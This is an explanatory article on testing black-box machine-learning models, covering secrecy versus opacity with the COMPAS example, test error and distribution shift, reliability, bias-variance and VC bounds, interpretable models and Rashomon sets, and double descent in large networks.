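# Testing black-box machine-learning models: how complexity affects performance and reliability, and what testing can assure

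## What a black-box model is, and what testing one measures

A black-box model is a machine-learning model that people have to judge by its behaviour because they cannot see, or cannot follow, how it computes outputs from inputs. Machine learning is a way of making software without writing its rules by hand. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), developers show a model many examples and correct its wrong outputs, and the model learns a procedure from them. The corrections adjust the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine what it computes. An image-recognition model may have hundreds of millions of weights and a language model billions, and a single weight rarely means anything in terms of the problem. Hospitals, courts and lenders already use such models. People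 deciding whether to rely on one cannot tell from its weights, so they run it and check how well it performs.

### Two senses of "black box"

A model can be called a black box for two reasons. Its owner may restrict access, letting outsiders see the outputs but keeping the rest private. The model may also be opaque, meaning that people cannot follow its computation even when they have every weight. Some models are both restricted and opaque, while others are only one or the other. Rudin (2018) draws a similar distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defining a black box as either a function too complicated for anyone to comprehend or a proprietary one.

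COMPAS is a good example of restricted access without much opacity. US courts use this commercial tool in bail and parole decisions to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again after release. Its formula is secret but probably simple. equivant, the company behind COMPAS, stated in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment "has six inputs only". It was replying to *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), which gave the number of features as 137. Rudin also wrote of more than 130 factors. According to equivant, most of the 137 are used in a separate assessment of a person's needs, but the figure of six still rests on the company's word.

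The secrecy also made claims of bias hard to check. The news organisation ProPublica had accused COMPAS of racial bias, using an analysis that assumed the score depends linearly on a defendant's age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, partly reconstructed the formula and found that it does not seem to be linear in age. Once they subtracted their estimate of the age component, COMPAS no longer necessarily depended on race. This leaves open whether it does, and their age component is itself a hypothesis. Anyone with a six-input formula could check the role of age directly.

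Models are now commonly opaque even to people who can inspect their internals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 among the "open-weight" models, whose weights anybody may download. A user with suitable hardware can run such a model at home and look at every number in it. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) acknowledges this access but focuses on methods that need only inputs and outputs, because the networks' complexity makes the internal information hard to use. According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), even researchers who have the learning algorithm, its settings, the training data and the source code, and so a complete representation of how the model learns, find it very hard to anticipate, even roughly, what effect a given way of choosing the starting weights will have. *Solving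 the Black Box Problem* (2019) traces both the opacity and the appeal of machine learning to developers' limited influence on how the system solves a problem. The system can therefore find solutions they would never have tried, but they do not understand the solution it reaches.

Secrecy and opacity need different remedies. Publishing a model's formula would end the secrecy but wouldn't make a complicated formula easier to understand. Rudin points out that people at least know which variables a public but complicated model uses, whereas they may not even be able to query a secret simple one. The owner of a secret formula also has a commercial reason to complicate it, because rivals could reverse-engineer a very simple one.

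Black-box access, in the strict sense, lets a tester only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the tester examine the model's weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) and its gradients (which show how the result would change if some number in the calculation changed slightly). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses "grey-box" for access between these two, with a partial view of internals such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the same term differently, for access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records without any view of the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers information such as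 training data, source code and documentation.

Outside evaluators of the most advanced models often get only black-box access, which limits them to black-box testing whether or not it is enough. They often get little time as well. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Errors on old data and on new

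Suppose an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into classes, flags photographs from a vehicle's camera that show a hazard. Its developers train it on a large collection of labelled photographs, then test it on 10,000 new ones. It gets 100 of them wrong.

The share of mistakes on the training photographs is the training error. Say it was 0.2%. The share on the fresh images is the test error, here 1%. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data:

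1.0% − 0.2% = 0.8 percentage points.

The training error is a poor guide by itself because a model can reach zero by memorising its training examples. A lookup table that stored every training photograph with its label would make no mistakes on those photographs but would be useless on new ones. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and test on these held-out data. equivant appealed to this rule when it defended COMPAS against an article that had compared the tool with a two-question scale. The company objected that the researchers had "likely" developed and tested the scale on the same data, which would have inflated its score. It offered no proof, but the principle is right. Held-out data also become less reliable with reuse. If developers try fifty versions of the classifier on the same 10,000 images and keep the best, they have in effect used those images to choose the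 model, and its score will tend to be too good.

Even a properly measured test error is an estimate. If the 10,000 images are a random sample, 100 errors are consistent with a true error rate between about 0.8% and 1.2%. The estimate holds only for the population the images came from. If 9,000 of them show daylight scenes, with 45 errors, and 1,000 show night scenes, with 55, the error rate is 0.5% by day and 5.5% by night. A haulage firm that used the same model and drove half its hours in the dark would see an error rate of about 3%, three times the test rate.

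A system's operational profile is the distribution of inputs it receives in use. A distribution shift is any difference between that profile and the distribution the training or test data came from. In the haulage case, only the mix of day and night differs, so the developers could correct for the shift if they knew the firm's hours. They could not correct for snow if none of the 10,000 images showed any.

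### From a test to a verdict

Engineers call this activity test and evaluation, and some institutions regulate it closely. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), for example, assigns responsibilities and provides procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A test starts with a claim, such as "in use, the classifier errs on at most 2% of images", and ends with a verdict on that claim. It requires a sample of inputs and a test oracle, which is the means of deciding whether an output is correct.

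The oracle is easy to provide for a program that adds up invoices. For the hazard classifier, it is a group of people who labelled the photographs, and they can make mistakes. If they mislabelled 50 of the 10,000, the test would count 50 errors against a flawless classifier. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) lists the oracle among the field's overarching problems, because in most scenarios testers have no reliable way to know the right output beforehand.

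Choosing which inputs to test is also difficult. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Ordinary software has enormous input spaces too, but a tester can read its code, see which inputs follow the same path, and try one or two from each group. Testers cannot group inputs this way when the model is opaque. The Department of Defense concludes in its guidebook that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their opacity and sensitivity to small changes in the input make it hard to generalise from particular tests.

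In the running example, the claim is false for the haulage firm even though the classifier passes a correctly run test. The top of the estimated range is 1.2%, well under the claimed 2%.

A verdict is meant to provide assurance, which is justified confidence, backed by stated evidence, that a system meets a stated claim. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), a sheet from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), uses the phrase "justified confidence". In it, the office's head of AI assurance says that different stakeholders need different levels of assurance, with different arguments and evidence. Jin (2025) also builds an assurance framework for the Pentagon around explicit claims. How much evidence is enough depends on how serious the consequences would be if the claim were false. The 10,000 images may be enough for a warehouse manager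 who can check each alarm in person, but a regulator who licenses driverless lorries should probably require more evidence.

### Performance and reliability

Performance is average success, and 99% accuracy is a statement about performance. Reliability is about the manner of the failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control, and found four parts to it:

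- Consistency: the system behaves the same way when someone runs it again under the same conditions.
- Robustness: small changes in the input or the surroundings do not make performance collapse.
- Predictability: the system signals when it is likely to be wrong. This includes calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency of success, so that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.
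- Safety: when the system does fail, the harm stays within bounds.

Rabanser and colleagues developed this for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, but it also applies to the hazard classifier. They stress that accuracy alone doesn't show whether a system fails predictably on certain tasks or at random.

The classifier's 100 errors show how much a single figure leaves open. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 images contain a hazard. If all 100 errors are false alarms, the classifier caught every hazard and the cost is some needless braking. If all 100 are misses, it let one hazard in five go by. (A program that never flagged anything would score 95% on this test.)

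It also matters whether the errors repeat. If errors on successive photographs of the same scene are independent, a majority vote over three photographs would cut the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000. But if the 100 misclassified images all show black ice in low sun, and the classifier misses it every time, voting would not help, and the vehicle would fail whenever it met those conditions.

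Most classifiers return a confidence score with each answer, but accuracy doesn't depend on it. If the 100 errors all fall among the 400 images with the lowest scores, a person who checks those 400 will catch every error. If the classifier instead reported 99% confidence on each mistake, the person would have to check nearly every image to catch them all.

### Complex models and complex functions

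"Complex", like "black box", is ambiguous. Model complexity is how wide a range of functions a model could represent. Function complexity is how complicated the function computed by the trained model is. A network with a billion weights has very high model complexity, but if every weight is zero, it returns the same output for every input, so the function it computes is very simple and not opaque. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (Allerbo and Schön, 2026) also uses the example of setting the parameters to zero, and describes model complexity as an upper limit on function complexity.

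They also give a less extreme example, from a curve-fitting method called Gaussian kernel ridge regression. It predicts the value at a new point *x* from the training points, giving more weight to those nearby:

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

Here y holds the training values, K the similarities between the training points, k(x) the similarities between them and the new point, and I is the identity matrix. The length scale, which enters through K and k(x), sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. A short length scale makes the model more complex because the curve can bend sharply from one point to the next. The regularisation, λ, affects the fitted curve but not the similarities. As λ grows without limit, the inverse and the prediction at every point shrink to zero, whatever the length scale. Allerbo and Schön compared two fits, and the one with the shorter length scale and heavier regularisation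 had the more complex model but the simpler function.

So the number of weights in the hazard classifier is a poor guide to how complex its rule is. Researchers also disagree about how to quantify either kind of complexity.

### The two disputes

One dispute is about how a model's complexity affects its mistakes. If the developers replaced the classifier with a model a hundred times larger, able to represent far more functions, it might make more mistakes on new photographs because it had fitted chance patterns in the training data, or it might make fewer. Its mistakes might also be easier or harder to anticipate. Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models are necessarily less interpretable, at least for structured data with meaningful features. She also grants that deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, has brought major gains in computer vision, the classifier's field.

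The other dispute is about what evidence is enough to justify putting the classifier on the road. It may be enough that the classifier has passed every behavioural test anyone thought to run, or somebody may also need to be able to explain or inspect the computation that produced those results. People can take either side regardless of their view on size. Someone can consistently believe that the largest models make the fewest errors and still refuse to rely on one that nobody has looked inside.

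## The case for simpler models

Statisticians preferred simple models long before opacity became a concern, because a model flexible enough to fit almost any data will also fit the noise, which will be different in new data. People who study decisions in courts, hospitals and banks later argued that whoever is accountable for a decision should be able to read the model behind it. This is practical only if simple models are accurate enough to use.

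### Bias and variance

Suppose that y depends on x through an unknown curve f, and that every measurement adds random noise ε with mean zero and variance σ²:

y = f(x) + ε

Someone fits a curve ĝ to a training sample. Another sample would have produced another curve, so let ḡ(x) be the average prediction at x over all the samples that might have turned up. The error on a new measurement at x is then

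y − ĝ(x) = ε + [f(x) − ḡ(x)] + [ḡ(x) − ĝ(x)]

Now square both sides and average over training samples and new noise. The cross terms vanish, because the new noise averages zero and is independent of the training sample, the last bracket also averages zero, and the middle bracket is a fixed number. This leaves

expected squared error = σ² + [f(x) − ḡ(x)]² + average of [ĝ(x) − ḡ(x)]²

No model can remove the noise, σ². The next term, the squared bias, is large when the model is too rigid to follow f. The last term, the variance, is large when the fitted curve changes a lot from sample to sample.

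Suppose the true curve is f(x) = x², and we measure it once at each of x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with noise of variance 1. The table gives the average results of fitting polynomials of increasing degree by least squares. All columns except the last are averages over the five points.

| Degree | Training error | Squared bias | Variance | Error on new measurements at the same points | Error on new measurements at x = 3 |
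|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 50.2 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 51.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 25.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 252 |

The training error keeps falling as the degree rises, so we cannot use it to choose the best degree. The polynomial of degree 4 has five coefficients, so it can pass through all five points and fit their noise. Its error on new measurements at those points is only slightly larger than the parabola's, but one step beyond the data it is 45 times as large. The harm from the extra flexibility therefore depends on where people use the model. On the classical view, the error on new data should keep growing as models become even more flexible, but researchers have since found cases where it falls again, which is called double descent.

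### A bound that assumes little about the data

From the 1960s on, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed a theory that needs no knowledge of the true curve and assumes only that the training data and the new data are independent draws from the same distribution. They measured model complexity by the VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of points that a class of two-way classifiers can "shatter". A class shatters a set if, for every way of labeling the points, at least one classifier in the class gets every label right. Straight lines in a plane can shatter three points that are not in a row, but no set of four, so d = 3.

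The VC dimension can be larger than the number of parameters. Classifiers that label a number x by the sign of sin(θx) have one parameter, θ, but they can shatter sets of any size, so their VC dimension is infinite.

Vapnik's bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a model trained on n examples:

test error ≤ training error + √( [d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / n )

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.10 at d = 10, 0.25 at d = 100 and 0.63 at d = 1,000. At d = 10,000 it is 1.30. No error rate can exceed 1, so there the bound is empty. (The formula is meant for d well below n in any case.)

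The VC dimension of an image network with hundreds of millions of weights is almost certainly far above 10,000. The resulting error bound is empty, so it is compatible with an error of 1% as well as 50%. People sometimes misread the high VC dimension as a prediction that the network will do badly.

The bound is also loose even where it applies. At d = 100, reducing the added term to 0.01 would take about 13.6 million training examples. By comparison, the 10,000 held-out images in the hazard example measured the classifier's error to within about 0.2 percentage points, regardless of its complexity. But the bound's guarantee covers every model in the class at once and requires no held-out data, which gives developers a reason to restrict the class before fitting.

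### Penalties for complexity

Structural risk minimisation uses the bound to choose a model. The developer arranges classes of models so that each contains the one before, finds the best fit in each, adds the bound's extra term to its training error, and picks the model with the lowest sum. Suppose that with 10,000 examples the training errors are 12% at d = 10, 3% at d = 100 and 0.5% at d = 1,000. The sums are about 22%, 28% and 64%, so the developer picks the model from the simplest class. That may well be the wrong choice. The procedure guards against the worst case, and most data are less difficult than that, so the model with a training error of 3% could easily do better on new data.

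The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, has a milder penalty:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the likelihood, which is how probable the fitted model makes the training data. The method selects the model with the lowest AIC. The factor of 2 on k comes from two equal effects, which the polynomials show. Each extra coefficient lets the curve fit a little more noise, which lowers the average training error by σ²/n and raises the error on new measurements by the same amount. The gap between the two errors therefore widens by 2σ²/n, or 0.4, per coefficient. Adding 0.4 per coefficient to the training errors in the table gives exactly the errors on new measurements at the same points, which are 4.0, 4.2, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0.

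For most other models, AIC is only an approximation. It also depends on k accurately reflecting the model's effective number of parameters, which in a large network may be far smaller than the number of weights.

Rudin uses a penalty of the same form to produce models that people can read. Her objective is the share of misclassified training examples plus λ times the size of the model, which might be its number of rules. With λ = 0.01, the model gains a rule only if the rule cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. Her penalty applies to the size of the chosen model, whereas AIC and the VC bound penalise the range of functions a model could represent.

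### The argument from accountability

Rudin objects to the common practice of keeping a black-box model and building a second model to explain it. She argues that the explanation cannot match the original everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the original. She would rather people used models that are interpretable from the start, meaning models whose form is constrained so that people in the field can use and check them.

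Rudin's case for simpler models rests largely on how models are used and sold. According to her, COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current charge into account. A judge has to adjust the score for it by hand, but cannot tell how far without the formula, and may not even know that the charge is missing. Companies also profit from selling predictions without suffering the consequences of wrong ones, while a prisoner could spend extra years in jail because of a typing mistake.

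Longer forms are more likely to contain typing mistakes. Rudin supposes that 1% of entries are wrong and notes that with more than 130 factors, over half of all surveys would contain a mistake. The exact figure for 130 entries is 73%. But if equivant is right that only six inputs feed the risk score, the chance of a mistake in at least one of them is about 6%. This part of Rudin's case therefore depends on how many inputs the score uses, which the company's secrecy makes hard to check.

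She also cites a neural network for chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of x-ray machine and was unrelated to the patient's lungs. She says an interpretable model would have made this impossible to miss, though the researchers did catch it in their opaque one.

Rudin considers a legal rule that would prohibit deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The stronger rule has no effect unless equally accurate interpretable models exist, and Rudin gives a theoretical reason to think they often do.

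### Rashomon sets

For most datasets, many models perform about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within some small margin of the best model's. If the best model errs on 20% of cases and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model that errs on at most 21%. The statistician Leo Breiman called this abundance of good models the "Rashomon effect", after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

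Rudin argues that when the Rashomon set is large, it probably contains an interpretable model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out assumptions under which simpler models can be proved to exist, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the argument in geometric form. It treats each model as a point, with models that predict alike close together, and assumes that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ. Any ball of radius δ that lies entirely inside the Rashomon set must then contain a simple model, and if four such balls fit in the set without overlapping, the set contains at least four simple models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes large Rashomon sets to noise in the world. When outcomes are noisy, the analyst has to use a simpler class of models, and a larger fraction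 of that class then looks about equally good.

Nobody can list every model in a large class, so *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different algorithms on the same data as a rough check on the size of the Rashomon set. If boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression all score about the same, the set is probably large.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about δ. If no simple model comes close to the complex ones, a large Rashomon set doesn't help. It is reasonable to expect simple models to come close when the inputs are variables such as age and number of previous convictions, but much less reasonable when they are pixels.

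A large Rashomon set also makes it risky to infer too much from any one model in it. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) shows three readable models of the COMPAS data that are about equally accurate but differ greatly in how they relate the inputs to rearrest. A judge who reads one of them learns how that model reaches its score, which is what accountability requires, but not why people reoffend. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them.

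### How accurate are simple models on tables?

The best-known example is a rule list from CORELS, an algorithm that finds the provably best list under Rudin's penalty. The list's three rules predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. According to Rudin, its true and false positive rates on data from Broward County, Florida, are similar to those of COMPAS.

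This is good evidence that courts gain little accuracy by paying for a secret formula. It is weaker evidence about complexity, because COMPAS is probably simple too and, according to Rudin, experts designed it without machine learning. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is a better test. FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team submitted an interpretable model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable and the black-box entries.

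Their model was additive. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, write the general form as

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ)

In an additive model, each input has its own curve, so a reader can plot all the curves and see everything the model does. Doohan and colleagues gathered 143 papers comparing additive models with neural networks on 430 datasets and found no consistent winner. Networks tended to do better on larger datasets and with more inputs, but that advantage shrank over the years.

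However, most of these networks were very small. Among those with a reported size, a network with 150 parameters ranked in the largest third. The results also depended heavily on who ran the comparison. For the most common classification measure, differences between papers accounted for 97% of the variation left after adjusting for factors such as field and dataset size. This is at least consistent with Rudin's earlier complaint that authors tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

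Erickson, Purucker and colleagues took more trouble to be fair to every method. For *TabArena* (2025), they picked 51 datasets by hand out of 1,053 and ran 16 models on them, tuning all but two. Their interpretable entry was the explainable boosting machine, an additive model that can also include curves for pairs of inputs. They rated the models with Elo scores, borrowed from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. They also measured how much lower the error of the best method on each dataset was, averaged over all 51. These are the results with tuning and with several tuned versions of each model combined:

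| Model | Type | Elo | How much lower the best method's error was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | neural network | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1,489 | 7.6% |
| Explainable boosting | additive | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | many averaged trees | 1,201 | 14.9% |
| Linear | weighted sum of inputs | 919 | 30.6% |

RealMLP's 277-point lead over explainable boosting implies that the network would win on about 83% of datasets. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, since explainable boosting's developers supplied its tuning ranges and some of its runs exceeded the time limit applied to the other methods. On average, then, interpretable models perform worse than the strongest opaque ones. The difference is often modest, with a 10% error under explainable boosting falling to about 8.6% with the best method. Explainable boosting even beat the random forest, which is opaque.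 Plain linear models trail the strongest opaque models by much more.

Smaller comparisons agree with this. In *XNNTab* (2025), boosted trees scored highest on six of seven datasets, but the best interpretable model was usually within 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Logistic regression, the traditional simple choice, scored only 0.224 on one dataset where boosted trees scored 0.638. The additive rule model in *FlagGAM* (2026) beat a linear baseline at predicting Californian house prices and wine quality but did worse than explainable boosting and tree ensembles. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers, explainable boosting and symbolic regression (a search for a formula that fits the data) consistently did best. For classification, no method was reliably best, so a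 developer who wants an interpretable classifier has to try several.

Opaque models have also improved since *TabArena* came out. On a later version of its leaderboard, which *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces with 99 entries, the leader won 94.6% of its comparisons with the others. Developers have tried to make some newer models partly readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes one that predicts by weighting training examples, and users can see the weights. Its average accuracy over 55 datasets was 82.87%, against 83.05% for the opaque network it adapts. But a neural network still decides which examples count as similar, so users can read only the final step.

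Rudin's claim that there is "often no significant difference" between simple and complex classifiers therefore looks too strong if it refers to today's best models on fixed datasets. But these benchmarks do not test her answer, which is that a readable model can help people improve the data. She reports that in a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came when the team read the models, noticed errors in the data and corrected them. Erickson and colleagues did not rework their inputs in this way, which they list as a limitation. Someone who corrects the data after reading an additive model might get better predictions than someone who runs the best network once, but a single project is weak evidence of how often that happens.

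### Images and language

Nobody has a three-rule model for images or text, the subject of most of the excitement about machine learning. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short rule about pixels would be useless. Rudin accepts this but argues that interpretability should mean something different for images. She starts from how people explain what they see. For example, a birdwatcher points to a bird's head or throat and says that it looks like a sparrow's.

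She and her colleagues built networks that work in a similar way. During training, the network picks out parts of images as prototypes for each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then compares parts of a new photograph with the prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to get a score for each class. The network uses these similarities and scores to classify the photograph, so they explain its decision without a second model. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes her team derived them from.

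This answers the objection only in part. A user can see that the network matched this throat to that one, but a deep network produces the measure of similarity, and nobody can tell why it counts the two throats as alike. If the network had matched them because of similar lighting, the display might look just as convincing. The method is even harder to apply to language, because a model that writes answers to open questions has no fixed list of classes and so no obvious set of prototypes to show.

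Rudin's proposed rule would forbid a black-box model only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. It would not forbid the hazard classifier or a chatbot, because their developers could fairly reply that nobody has shown them such an alternative.

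## The case for larger models

Developers of image and language models choose larger models because they expect them to make fewer errors, not merely because they lack a readable alternative. Many networks with more weights than training examples predict new data well, although on the classical account they should predict it poorly, as the polynomial with enough coefficients to pass through every point did.

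### Networks that can memorise anything

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much an ordinary image network can memorise. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. This left nothing to learn, so they expected training to fail or at least slow down a lot. They changed nothing else, and compared the results with training on the true labels. These are the results for two networks without any regularisation, which is any technique that steers training towards simpler solutions, such as a penalty on large weights:

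| Network | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Plain three-layer | 1,735,178 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain three-layer | 1,735,178 | random | 100% | 10.48% |

Both networks memorised the random labels perfectly, and training took only slightly longer. Because the labels were random, the networks did no better than guessing on new images. When the team replaced the photographs with random pixels, the networks fitted those too. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels without retuning.

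This makes the classical bounds uninformative for such networks. A bound that depends only on the class of models and the number of examples must be the same for both sets of labels. With random labels, the small Inception network's generalisation gap is 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least that large. The same bound then applies to the true labels, where the gap is only 14 points. The VC bound is of this kind. Bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example changes the trained model, have the same problem because uniform stability also ignores the labels.

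The network's fit to the random labels shows that training can reach more than a small, simple part of what the network could represent. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, if the reachable class were simple, the network would have failed to fit those labels, and training error would have been high.

Explicit regularisation is not the whole answer either. With three kinds of it turned on, the ImageNet network reached 77.84% test accuracy on the true labels. Turning them all off lowered accuracy to 59.80%, a large drop but still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. The number of weights also explains little by itself. The two networks in the table are about the same size and both fit the training data perfectly, but one is right on 86% of new images and the other on 52%.

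This shows only that the usual reason for expecting size to hurt does not apply to these networks. Evidence that size helps has to come from experiments that vary it.

### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained series of increasingly large models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One series used random Fourier features, which are equivalent to a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer, so training adjusts only the final weights. With 10,000 training images, the test error first fell and then rose, as classical theory predicts. It peaked at 10,000 features, just enough to fit every training image, and the model was useless as a classifier at that size. With more features, the error fell again and ended up below its earlier minimum.

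They called this pattern double descent. The interpolation threshold is the point at which the model can just fit the data exactly. They found the same curve when they trained all the weights of a two-layer network. With 4,000 images in ten classes, the network's threshold came at about 40,000 weights, or only 50 hidden units. They also found it in random forests when they grew the trees until they fitted the data and then added more trees.

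Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the pattern in modern deep networks, and found that it depended on training time as well as size. They explained both with a quantity called effective model complexity, which is the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Their hypothesis is that the error peaks when this number is close to the number of training examples. Longer training raises the effective complexity, and so does a larger network. (The quantity is easy to understand but, as Allerbo and Schön point out, often impossible to compute.)

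More training can make a model worse for a while. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) describes image networks of different widths trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. In networks wide enough to fit the data, the test error fell, rose and fell again during training. In narrower networks, the test error had not come down after 4,000 passes through the data.

More training data can also hurt test performance. An updated version of *Deep double descent* mentions cases where even quadrupling the training examples did so. A model well past the threshold with the small dataset may be right at it with the large one. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), this happens with medium-sized models trained for a fixed, large number of passes.

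The same paper notes that double descent in deep networks is most prominent when experimenters deliberately add wrong labels. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes a well-known set of Nakkiran's runs in which 15% of the labels were wrong. A hazard classifier trained on carefully checked labels might show a much smaller peak in test error, or none.

### Why the error peaks

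Linear regression is simple enough for an exact calculation. Suppose each of n training examples has p independent, normally distributed features with variance 1. The value to predict is y = xᵀβ + ε, where β holds the true coefficients and the noise ε has variance σ². The features are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction, so the excess error (the error on new data minus the unavoidable σ²) is the squared distance between the fitted and true coefficients.

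With fewer features than examples, least squares has a unique solution. Writing X for the n-by-p table of features, its coefficients miss the true ones by (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε, and averaging the squared length of this over training samples gives

excess error = σ²p / (n − p − 1), for p < n − 1

As p approaches n, the denominator approaches zero. Some combinations of features then hardly vary in the training sample, although they vary normally in new data. Least squares can fit the noise with such a combination only by giving it a very large coefficient.

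With more features than examples, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly. Suppose we take the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. It always lies in the n-dimensional space that the training examples span. On average that space captures a fraction n/p of β's squared length, and the fit misses the rest:

excess error = ‖β‖²(1 − n/p) + σ²n / (p − n − 1), for p > n + 1

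The noise term now shrinks as p grows, because the model spreads its fit to the noise across more features. If a single training example has a target value of 2 and one feature, equal to 1, the coefficient must be 2 and its square is 4. If the example has four features, all equal to 1, the minimum-norm solution gives each a coefficient of 0.5, and the squares add up to 1.

Both formulas follow from a theorem of Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. With n = 100 and σ² = ‖β‖² = 1, they give:

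| Features, p | Error from missed signal | Error from fitted noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 90 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 0.09 | 11.1 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 |

The error falls a second time, but the second descent doesn't help here. Always predicting zero, without using the data, gives an excess error of 1.0, and the model with ten features has one-ninth of that error. The example also puts large models at a disadvantage, because the model in every row has exactly the features that matter. A larger p therefore makes the problem harder without supplying any feature that a smaller model lacked.

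The same formulas show how more data can hurt. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this effect by fixing the number of features and varying the number of examples. With 110 features, the excess error is 1.4 for 50 examples, 11.2 for 100 and 1.2 for 200. Somebody who only doubled the data from 50 to 100 would wrongly conclude that the new examples were bad.

### When the larger model wins

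Real features are rarely isotropic. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) also starts its proof from isotropic features, but acknowledges that they often have little practical use. Real models are also usually misspecified, meaning they lack some of what they need, and a larger model may supply what is missing.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu give an example with 100 relevant features, 40 training examples, a total signal of 1 and noise of variance 0.04. If the analyst picks features at random, their theorem gives an excess error of 1.00 with no features, 1.7 with 20, 1.5 with 60 and 0.63 with all 100. The largest model therefore has the lowest error, even though it fits the noise exactly. But if the squared coefficients fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the analyst knows the features' order of importance, using only the top 14 reduces the excess error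 to 0.08.

So the case for a larger model depends heavily on whether anyone knows which features matter. A credit analyst often has a good idea, which is consistent with how well small models do on tabular data. But nobody can name the 14 most important pixels for spotting a hazard in an image.

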